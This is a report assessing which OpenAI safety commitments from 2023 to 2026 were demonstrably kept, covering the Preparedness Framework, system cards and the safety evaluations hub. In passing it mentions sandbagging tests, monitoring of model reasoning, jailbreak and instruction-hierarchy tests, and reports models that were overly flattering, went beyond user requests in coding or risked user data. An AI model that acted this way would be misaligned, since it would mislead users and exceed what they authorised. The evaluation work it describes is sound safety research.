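# Safety commitments OpenAI demonstrably kept, 2023 to 2026

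## What OpenAI promised, and when a promise counts as kept

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of AI models. Since 2023 it has made written safety promises, some in its own policies and others jointly with other companies in agreements that governments brokered. The promises cover how OpenAI tests new models for dangerous abilities, what it publishes about the tests, which outsiders may examine a model before release, and when the company must hold a model back. All were voluntary at first. OpenAI has broken some and kept others, and telling which is which depends on their exact wording and dates.

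### The promises in date order

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* gives the full text of the eight commitments. The companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. They also promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial testing results. The other commitments cover information sharing, the security of unreleased models, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated audio and images, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

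The words "within scope" matter because, where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 among the examples of that frontier. OpenAI could therefore release a cheaper model that is no more powerful than those already on the market without a safety report and still keep the commitments. It is also unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means the day of release, a model that only matches a rival's is exempt too. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

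On 18 December 2023, OpenAI published the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which set rules for testing models for severe risks and for the safeguards each level of risk requires. OpenAI (2023) rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Its central rule was that only models with "a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". The post-mitigation score is a model's rating after OpenAI has added safeguards. A model that still scored "critical" after safeguards could not be developed further. OpenAI also promised a regularly updated scorecard of its ratings, independent audits, a dedicated Preparedness team and safety drills, which it recommended holding at least once a year.

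In May 2024, sixteen organisations, again including OpenAI, signed the next set of commitments, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. Each also agreed to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. If they could not keep risks below those thresholds, they would "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

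On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced an agreement with OpenAI. According to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the institute's parent agency, NIST, the memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". In the announcement, NIST did not define "major" or give a minimum number of days for testing before a release.

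OpenAI replaced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework with version 2 on 15 April 2025. In the new version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised not to deploy its most capable models until it had built safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks of severe harm. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release".

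OpenAI may publish a third version. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it.

### How the framework works

Version 2 covers a narrow class of dangers. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three Tracked Categories meet those criteria. Other risks, including nuclear threats and a model's ability to act alone over long periods, are Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds.

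Each Tracked Category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route to such harm with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical | What High requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before external release |
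| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Automates AI research fully | Security controls |

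At Critical, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place earlier, while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans a release. In April 2025 it had not yet specified those safeguards, so the rule for all three categories was to "halt further development" until it had.

The process covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, agents that substantially advance the state of the art, including significant ones that only staff use, and existing models whose conditions of use change so much that earlier reports no longer apply. For each covered model, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, each with a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available supporting software, to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, but it still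 treats the result as a lower bound.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The SAG considers the evaluation scores but isn't bound by them. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report that describes the ways the harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The SAG may then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release.

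The SAG only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair, and can decide without the SAG taking part. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can review its decisions and require reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, describes the committee as able to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

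Under one further exception, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

People inside OpenAI therefore make every binding judgement in the process, and "sufficiently minimize" is not defined numerically. It is much easier for an outsider to check whether OpenAI published its findings and described its safeguards than to check whether those safeguards were good enough.

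### When a promise counts as kept

A promise is demonstrably kept if OpenAI wrote it down before acting on it, if the wording was specific enough that OpenAI could have broken it, and if the public can check that the promised act took place. How strong a kept promise is as evidence depends partly on whether anyone outside OpenAI confirmed it and on what OpenAI gave up to keep it.

On the day of the Seoul summit, OpenAI (2024) described the new commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken" and pointed to the framework it had adopted the previous December. It had therefore already published a framework when it promised to publish one. This is compliance in a sense, but it cannot show that the promise changed what the company did. The pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not contain is different because it applies to later decisions.

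Many of the commitments are also too loose to break. Any AI company with a few researchers in the right area can claim to "prioritize research on societal risks", whereas a company that publishes no report on a major new model has clearly failed to keep a promise to do so. Some clauses in Version 2 fall in between. OpenAI will have third parties evaluate a model's capabilities if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible", so a release with no outside evaluation need not break the rule. In the beta, OpenAI made a firmer commitment to have qualified, independent third parties audit the scorecard evaluations, though it could choose when.

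OpenAI wrote in version 2 of the framework that it expected to update it again before any model reached Critical. When OpenAI gave its Astra model that rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement, so the prediction seems not to have come true. This is not a broken promise, although someone reading the framework in 2025 could fairly have relied on the prediction.

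Requiring that the public can see the act excludes some promises OpenAI may have kept. Anyone can read a published test report, but the beta also provided for a monthly internal report to the SAG, leadership and the board. OpenAI may have produced one every month without leaving a public trace. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the Preparedness team still exists: the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026, and OpenAI says it remains. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from public documents, and a promise they cannot check does not count as demonstrably kept.

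Outside confirmation was weak from the start. Some of the White House commitments called for third-party oversight but, as Fortune noted, did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. OpenAI's own progress reports show what it claims to have done. An account from a government tester with access to the model is much stronger evidence, because the tester can contradict the company.

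How much a rule demands of OpenAI helps show whether it constrains the company or merely describes what it would have done anyway. Putting test results on a web page takes little effort, but other measures demand more. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and reward, was on hold. A promise that takes little effort can still count as kept, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do under commercial pressure.

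### New initiatives and rewritten promises

Companies often present new work as proof that they have kept old commitments. OpenAI's February 2025 update was meant to show progress on the commitments from the Seoul summit and the earlier one at Bletchley. It lists published safety reports and government testing, both of which OpenAI had previously promised in writing. It also lists a clean-energy hackathon and 1-800-ChatGPT, an experimental telephone service. These may be worthwhile, but OpenAI had not promised either of them in the commitments. The White House commitment to help with society's greatest challenges is so broad that almost any project would fit it, including the hackathon. A new initiative can become a test of whether OpenAI keeps its promises if the company later commits in writing to continuing it.

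Promises that OpenAI later rewrote are harder to judge. In the February 2025 update, OpenAI confirmed that its "medium" rule was still in force, but two months later it abolished the "low" and "medium" levels in version 2. It also changed how it evaluates safeguards. Under the beta, OpenAI was to run the same evaluations on a model before and after adding safeguards. In version 2 it called that approach "flawed" and now assesses each safeguard directly. The old rule therefore applies only to releases between 18 December 2023 and 15 April 2025, and a model released later, rated High and with safeguards in place, neither keeps nor breaks it. OpenAI also promised a dedicated Preparedness team in the beta but did not list it among the decision-making bodies in version 2, so even if the Financial Times is right that the team was disbanded, this would not clearly breach the later text.

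Rewriting a promise does not cancel what already fell due under the old wording, and companies that signed the Seoul commitments must also explain the rewriting. The signatories accepted that their approaches "may evolve", on condition that they publicly explained the changes and their reasons. OpenAI attached a change log of twelve items to version 2 and gave reasons for several of the larger changes, including the removal of persuasion risks, which in its view do not fit the definition of severe harm. It was less candid about testing. In the beta, OpenAI had promised to evaluate versions of a model fine-tuned (trained further) for particular kinds of misuse. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what OpenAI might do if it planned to release a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model), and the log presents the revised approach as "more detail".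 On that evidence, OpenAI only partly kept its Seoul promise to explain its changes.

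## Preparedness scorecards and system cards, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 OpenAI has published safety reports, called system cards, for most of its major models, in some cases weeks after releasing the model. Each card describes the safety tests OpenAI ran on the model, the results, and the safeguards it added. Until April 2025 OpenAI also used the cards to provide the risk scorecard it had promised in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework.

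### What the scorecard had to contain

In the beta, OpenAI promised to "maintain a dynamic (i.e., frequently updated) Scorecard" of the risk in each of its four categories. Each category would have two ratings, one for the model before OpenAI added safeguards (the "pre-mitigation" rating) and one for the model with safeguards. OpenAI included a sample scorecard with invented ratings.

OpenAI would base the pre-mitigation rating on the "worst known case", meaning the most dangerous performance its staff could get out of the model. It would run the tests before, during and after training, and again whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

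The beta defined each risk level in words but included no tests. OpenAI left the details of the tests to the scorecard section, which it intended to update frequently. Until it filled in that section, outsiders could not see how OpenAI decided that a model met the definition of "medium".

The promise had no deadline, and its wording did not include "public". But the scorecard was one of three sections of a public document, so it is fair to read this as a promise to publish, and OpenAI did later publish its scorecards. The missing deadline is more of a problem because a late scorecard does not clearly break the promise, although OpenAI could hardly call a scorecard "frequently updated" before publishing one.

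### GPT-4o: 87 days without a full scorecard

When OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it wrote on the launch page that the model "does not score above Medium risk in any of these categories". It gave no individual ratings, so each category could have been low or medium.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, complained about this repeatedly. In late July OpenAI added a short "Risk Scorecard" section near the bottom of the page, with one overall rating of medium both before and after safeguards. OpenAI labelled the section "Updated May 8, 2024", but Stein-Perlman compared archived copies of the page and found it first appeared between 24 and 26 July.

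In *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard* (2024), he argued that this was still not what OpenAI had committed to publish. The overall rating is the highest rating in any category, whereas the framework called for a rating in each one. OpenAI had also published nothing about how it had tested GPT-4o, though he believed the White House commitments required it to. He wrote that he would probably have accepted a delay if OpenAI had admitted it was behind schedule and explained its plan. He was most frustrated that OpenAI took public credit for following the framework without acknowledging where it had fallen short.

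Stein-Perlman had read the text correctly. OpenAI published the full card on 8 August, five days after his post. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rates three of the four categories low and persuasion "borderline medium". Stein-Perlman then added a note to his post thanking OpenAI for the scorecard it had promised, although he found the card light on detail about the framework tests. His note is good outside confirmation because he was the person who had complained.

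The delay did not hide a bad result, since the detailed ratings were more reassuring than the sentence in May. Stein-Perlman suspected that OpenAI had not decided between low and medium in some categories by then, and the card does not show whether it had.

Part of the delay may have come from GPT-4o's voice features, which take up much of the card. More than 100 outside red teamers tested the model from early March to late June, using its voice mode in the iPhone app in the last of four phases. But OpenAI had already released the text version in May. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue their own goals, examined GPT-4o only after that release. In a second post, also titled *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), Stein-Perlman called this "better than nothing" but said that testing before release would be much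 better. A commenter found no mention of fine-tuning in the tests, although OpenAI had promised in the beta to test versions fine-tuned for misuse.

OpenAI therefore kept the scorecard promise for GPT-4o about twelve weeks after the release, and possibly without all the testing it had promised.

### The o1 scorecard as a worked example

The system card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, shows how a scorecard worked. OpenAI (2024) published it on 5 December 2024, the day it released the model. The Safety Advisory Group rated o1 medium overall, with ratings of medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and low for cybersecurity and model autonomy.

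The group gave o1 the same ratings with safeguards as without them, "to err on the side of caution", so the ratings did not show how much the safeguards helped. Readers could learn that only from the individual tests, some of which OpenAI ran both with and without safeguards. The summary scorecards at the head of OpenAI's next system cards, for o3-mini and deep research, had only one rating per category.

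OpenAI based o1's medium rating for chemical and biological threats on about ten kinds of test. It began with long written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. Without safeguards, o1 did well on the four physical stages and poorly on the idea stage. OpenAI then asked 46 biology experts to compare the models' answers with strong answers from other experts who had used the internet. The reviewers preferred o1's answer 75% of the time for accuracy and 80% of the time for how easy it would be to carry out in a laboratory. Six experts also used o1 for a week, and all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone.

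Other results were more reassuring. OpenAI asked models to find the errors in 108 common laboratory protocols, and every model scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. When OpenAI ran o1 as an agent, the model never succeeded in ordering synthetic DNA. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security and the life sciences, used the model to try to design new chemical and biological threats in 34 scenarios. They rated 22 of the scenarios medium, 12 low and none high.

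OpenAI concluded from this that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which was enough for a medium rating. For a high rating, o1 would have had to enable an expert to develop a novel threat or give meaningful help to people with only basic training. The Signature Science specialists found that o1 gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing feasible novel threats. OpenAI reasoned that o1 could not meaningfully help novices because they would still lack hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace.

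The o1 system card lists OpenAI's tests, so readers can see where this argument is weakest. OpenAI relied on experts, written questions and automated agents, and none of the listed tests measured what a novice could do with the model's help. The claim about laboratory skills is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a test result. The rating depends heavily on that claim because experts often preferred o1's answers to those of other experts.

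OpenAI also published evidence for its other ratings. In cybersecurity, it gave o1 more than a hundred hacking puzzles, with up to 12 attempts at each, and the model solved 13% of the professional-level ones. In persuasion, OpenAI collected 3,000 human ratings of arguments by models and by users of an online debate forum. A randomly chosen o1 argument had roughly an 80 to 90% chance of being rated above a human one. OpenAI treated anything above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman.

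OpenAI also disclosed several limits of its o1 testing. It described the results as a lower bound on what o1 could do. It had tested a near-final version, so the numbers for the released model might differ slightly. The nuclear assessment used no classified information. US and UK government institutes had also tested o1, but OpenAI left their results out of the system card.

METR and Apollo Research both contributed findings to the card. METR did not consider its result a good upper bound, partly because it thought about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. Both organisations ran their own tests, which do not replace the independent audits OpenAI had promised in the beta, in which outsiders would reproduce OpenAI's results or review its methods. The beta set no dates for those audits, so their absence from a particular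 card did not break the promise.

### Deep research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports, for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025 (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). In a note added to the announcement the next day, OpenAI said it had rated the underlying model, an early version of o3, as medium risk and would publish a system card "when we widen access to Plus users".

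OpenAI kept this promise. It opened deep research to Plus users on 25 February and published its *Deep research System Card* (2025) the same day. The software developer Simon Willison independently recorded both events that day in a piece also titled *Deep research System Card* (2025).

Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, had nonetheless used the product for 23 days without a card. In the card, OpenAI rated it medium in all four categories, the highest ratings at which the beta allowed a release. OpenAI called the early access a "limited release". The White House commitments cover "public releases", and a product that anyone can buy for $200 is arguably public. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI kept that general promise, although it did keep the specific one, which it made only after the launch. OpenAI explained in the card that it had used the time before the wider release to test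 some risks further. That is a reasonable use of a staged launch, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't publish the earlier results on 2 February.

OpenAI could publish on time when it chose to. Two days after the deep research card, OpenAI (2025) released GPT-4.5 and its card together.

OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family of models on 14 April 2025 and never published a system card for it. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and that OpenAI would therefore not publish a separate card.

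OpenAI later gave a longer defence to the news site CyberScoop for its article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing on OpenAI's newest*. The company cited version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which covers releases with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", and the White House commitments, which apply only to models more powerful than the industry frontier.

The White House argument is sound if OpenAI was right about GPT-4.1's abilities. The argument from version 2 has a problem with dates, because OpenAI published version 2 on 15 April, the day after it released GPT-4.1. The beta was therefore still in force at the release. (CyberScoop reversed the order when it described GPT-4.1 as the first model since the change.) The beta's deployment rule applied to "models" without an exception for less powerful ones, so OpenAI needed some basis for concluding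 that GPT-4.1 was at medium or below, but it did not publish one.

However, OpenAI had promised a scorecard of its current risk levels, not a report on every model. If GPT-4.1 was no more dangerous than deep research, the existing scorecard was still accurate. GPT-4.1's missing system card is best described as a gap in the record rather than a clear breach.

SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming services, tested GPT-4.1 in a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules, running more than 1,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. These failures have little to do with the severe harms in the Preparedness Framework, and SplxAI got better results after it spent four to five hours writing new instructions for the model. But a business switching from GPT-4o would want to know about them, and OpenAI could have covered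 them in a system card.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected mainly to how OpenAI handled the change in its commitments, and wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed away from an earlier promise. He accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, and thought it was better to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it.

### What version 2 put in the scorecard's place

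Version 2 has no low or medium level, so the ratings in a system card now show only whether a model has reached High or Critical in each category. OpenAI also publishes some ongoing test results on a separate web page, the safety evaluations hub.

With version 2, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release, whereas the beta had set no date. An 87-day wait like the one for GPT-4o would clearly breach the new wording. However, OpenAI decides which releases count as frontier models, and its answer on GPT-4.1 shows that this decision can determine whether the promise applies.

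Readers also lost some information. On the old scale, they could see that o1 was a greater concern in persuasion than in autonomy. Now they can't tell a model far below High from one just below it unless OpenAI explains the difference in the text. OpenAI also no longer rates persuasion, and it has replaced the second rating, which took safeguards into account, with a written case that its safeguards are sufficient.

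The table gives the dates and ratings for seven releases. Releases up to April 2025 fell under the beta, and later ones fell under version 2.

| Release | Date of release | Date of card | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | Persuasion borderline medium, other three low |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | CBRN and persuasion medium, cybersecurity and autonomy low |
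| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | CBRN, persuasion and autonomy medium, cybersecurity low |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | Medium in all four |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No card | None published |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Treated as High in biology and chemistry |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | Treated as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, below High in AI self-improvement |

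OpenAI also published cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it released on 5 March 2026 according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and for GPT-5.5.

### What a reader can check in the GPT-5.6 card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers Sol, the most capable of three models, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. More than 30 of its nearly 80 pages concern dangerous capabilities.

The card has a finding for each Tracked Category and a chapter on safeguards, as OpenAI promised in version 2. OpenAI also published results that make its models look worse. On deliberately difficult prompts about gore, 80% of GPT-5.5's responses were acceptable, compared with about 71% of Sol's and 59% of Luna's. Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding accidental damage to users' data, and Luna was considerably worse. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for in coding tasks more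 often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

Outside organisations provided some of the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute tested the models' alignment and safeguards, and how well humans could monitor the models' reasoning. Apollo Research looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests. OpenAI wrote the card, but either organisation could contradict it if it misrepresented their work.

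Most of the numbers are much harder to verify. OpenAI draws many of its test prompts from private ChatGPT conversations, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. It also warned that the scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. In this card it merged the hate and harassment categories and renamed another. Readers who want to know whether OpenAI's models are getting safer have to rely on the comparisons OpenAI chose to include.

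The card's forecasts show both the effort involved and the limits. To predict how Sol would behave after release, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last response in each, and used automated graders to count violations. It estimated, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's responses would break its harassment policy. It found only two statistically significant changes from GPT-5.5: disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Even these two findings are tentative, because OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. With that method, roughly one in ten categories with no real change would appear to have changed by chance.

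Forecasts are valuable in a safety report because later events can prove them wrong. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed its method so much that it could not fairly compare them with what happened. It disclosed this and promised to prioritise such checks in future cards, a promise specific enough to test when the next card appears.

Some of the headline claims about safeguards are weaker evidence. OpenAI wrote that its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models. The increase could reflect better detection, a broader definition of harmful activity, or more blocking of innocent users, which OpenAI acknowledged as a drawback. OpenAI also used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests.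 That figure measures OpenAI's effort rather than the safety of the result.

### Publication as a legal duty

By the time OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card, reporting on its most powerful models was no longer voluntary. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies sign the EU code voluntarily, but they use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act.

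OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting its risk assessments and safeguards for each covered model in a report, which California calls a transparency report and the EU code calls a model report. OpenAI also publishes details of the assessments in system cards or similar documents when it launches a model. The legally required reports and the voluntary cards therefore cover much of the same material.

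The legal rules are broader than OpenAI's own in some respects. Their threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They also cover harmful manipulation, including election interference, which overlaps with the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped in 2025. OpenAI has not resumed rating models for persuasion. It describes its approach as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

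OpenAI must also consider every six months whether to update the model report for each of its most capable models in the EU. It can skip this if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. It must review the governance framework at least once a year, and publish a list of any material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days.

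Because of these duties, OpenAI would probably have faced legal trouble if it had published nothing about the risks of GPT-5.6, so the card's existence is weak evidence of voluntary good faith. Features that the law may not require, such as forecasts that could turn out to be wrong, are somewhat better evidence. The cards for o1, deep research and GPT-4.5 are stronger evidence still, because no such law applied when OpenAI published them. But in the same period, OpenAI released the GPT-4o card late and published none for GPT-4.1.

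## The public safety evaluations hub

On 14 May 2025 OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with safety test scores for many of its models side by side. System cards cover a model's safety at launch, but OpenAI said the hub would let it "share metrics on an ongoing basis" (*Safety evaluations hub*, 2025).

When OpenAI launched the hub, critics had been accusing it of rushing its safety tests and leaving out reports, and it had withdrawn an overly flattering update of GPT-4o weeks earlier. 이 (2025), in *Safety evaluations hub*, a seminar presentation at Seoul National University, said that the page's stated purpose was transparency but that OpenAI was really responding to these controversies. That may be right, but OpenAI's motive doesn't affect whether it kept its launch promises.

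### What the hub measured

The hub covered four families of tests, all of them text-based.

The disallowed content tests check whether a model produces material that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful content or illicit advice. OpenAI gives the model prompts, and an automated grader checks each response against the policies. The main score, "not_unsafe", is the share of responses that pass. A model could get a perfect score by refusing every request, so OpenAI also measures how often the model complies with harmless ones.

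Jailbreak tests use prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Some come from StrongReject, an academic benchmark of common attacks, and others from human red teamers.

OpenAI tested for hallucinations, or factual errors, with two sets of questions. SimpleQA has four thousand questions with short answers, and PersonQA asks about people. The models had to answer without searching the web.

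The instruction hierarchy tests give a model conflicting instructions. System messages have the highest priority, followed by messages from an app's developer and then the user's. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, a third-party tutorial, describes one test in which the model plays a maths tutor who must not give away the solution, and the user tries to trick it into doing so.

eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is Making AI Models More* (2025) gives the range of scores across models five days after the launch. Higher is better in every row.

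| Family | Test | Scores, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Avoiding unsafe output, standard prompts | About 0.99 for most models |
| Disallowed content | Complying with harmless requests | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| Jailbreaks | StrongReject | 0.23 to 0.85 |
| Jailbreaks | Attacks by human red teamers | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Hallucinations | Accuracy on SimpleQA | 0.09 to 0.59 |
| Hallucinations | Accuracy on PersonQA | 0.17 to 0.70 |
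| Instruction hierarchy | System against user | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Instruction hierarchy | Developer against user | 0.15 to 0.77 |
| Instruction hierarchy | System against developer | 0.55 to 0.93 |

### GPT-4.1's jailbreak score

GPT-4.1 had the lowest StrongReject score, 0.23, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*. OpenAI tries many known jailbreak techniques on each harmful request, then measures how safe the model's responses are to the 10% that work best on that request. GPT-4.1 stayed safe roughly 23% of the time against those techniques. The success rate across all jailbreak attempts was lower than 77%, because the other techniques worked less well.

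GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 against the human red teamers' prompts, which VentureBeat took as a sign of "more robust real-world safety under typical use". That reading is generous because the StrongReject attacks come from published research, where anyone who wants to misuse the model can find them.

This score is also the best argument for the hub. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card a month before the hub opened. When it added the model to ChatGPT on the hub's opening day, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote that GPT-4.1 "performs at parity with GPT-4o" on the standard safety evaluations, as Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* reported. Readers of the hub could see that GPT-4.1 did well on ordinary harmful requests but was unusually weak against known jailbreaks. They could also see that o3 and the smaller GPT-4o mini did better on StrongReject.

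A system card published at launch can compare a model only with models that already exist. A business can use a page that OpenAI keeps up to date to check whether the model it uses has fallen behind newer ones, or whether an update has made it worse.

### Did OpenAI keep the hub up to date?

No earlier promise required OpenAI to build the hub, so its launch was a new initiative. A system card was enough to meet OpenAI's commitments to report on new models. The closest precedent was the beta framework's promise of a scorecard, but that promise had lapsed a month before the hub launched and concerned severe risks, which the hub does not cover.

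OpenAI promised in writing, on the hub's first day, to "update the hub periodically". Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*, reported for TechCrunch that OpenAI also intended to update it with "major model updates". The first wording sets no interval, so even one update a year would arguably satisfy it. The second is much easier to test. OpenAI released GPT-5, a major model, in August 2025, so its scores should have appeared on the hub at about that time.

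At launch, the hub included GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3, o3-mini and several versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI revised the page at least once after that. The tutorial, which was online by February 2026, lists Production Benchmarks, a set of tests that OpenAI introduced only in July 2025, and a "verified" variant of SimpleQA that was not on the original page. But it doesn't list the models on the page or date the changes, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI added GPT-5 in August, months later or not at all.

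OpenAI therefore kept the looser promise at least minimally. The evidence does not show that OpenAI kept the stricter one, because none of it connects an update of the hub to the release of a particular model.

OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) still listed the hub among the company's safety measures. By May 2026, OpenAI's main safety page linked to a different site with the words "explore the deployment safety hub", and the link was still there in August 2026, according to copies kept by ConductAtlas, which archives old versions of company web pages. The link doesn't establish that OpenAI had stopped updating the original hub.

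### The Deployment Safety site

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* is a collection of system cards and updates to them. OpenAI describes its purpose as sharing technical safety work, "including how deployed models perform in evaluations". On 24 November 2026 its front page listed eight updates:

- a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse
- the GPT-6 Cyber system card
- the ChatGPT Images 2.6 system card
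- an addendum to the GPT-Rosalind-6 system card
- an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna system card, dated 29 October
- an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card, covering GPT-6.1 Terra
- the GPT-Live-1.1 system card
- an October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Half of these are addenda or updates to earlier reports, so OpenAI was still publishing results after launch, which was the main purpose of the hub. It had started doing this well before 2026. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the one launched on 3 October.

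Some of the later updates contain unwelcome results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported that the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI said it had not seen an increase in undesirable responses in online experiments, and promised to investigate the difference. The update also included the first tests OpenAI had published of how its models behave with users under 18.

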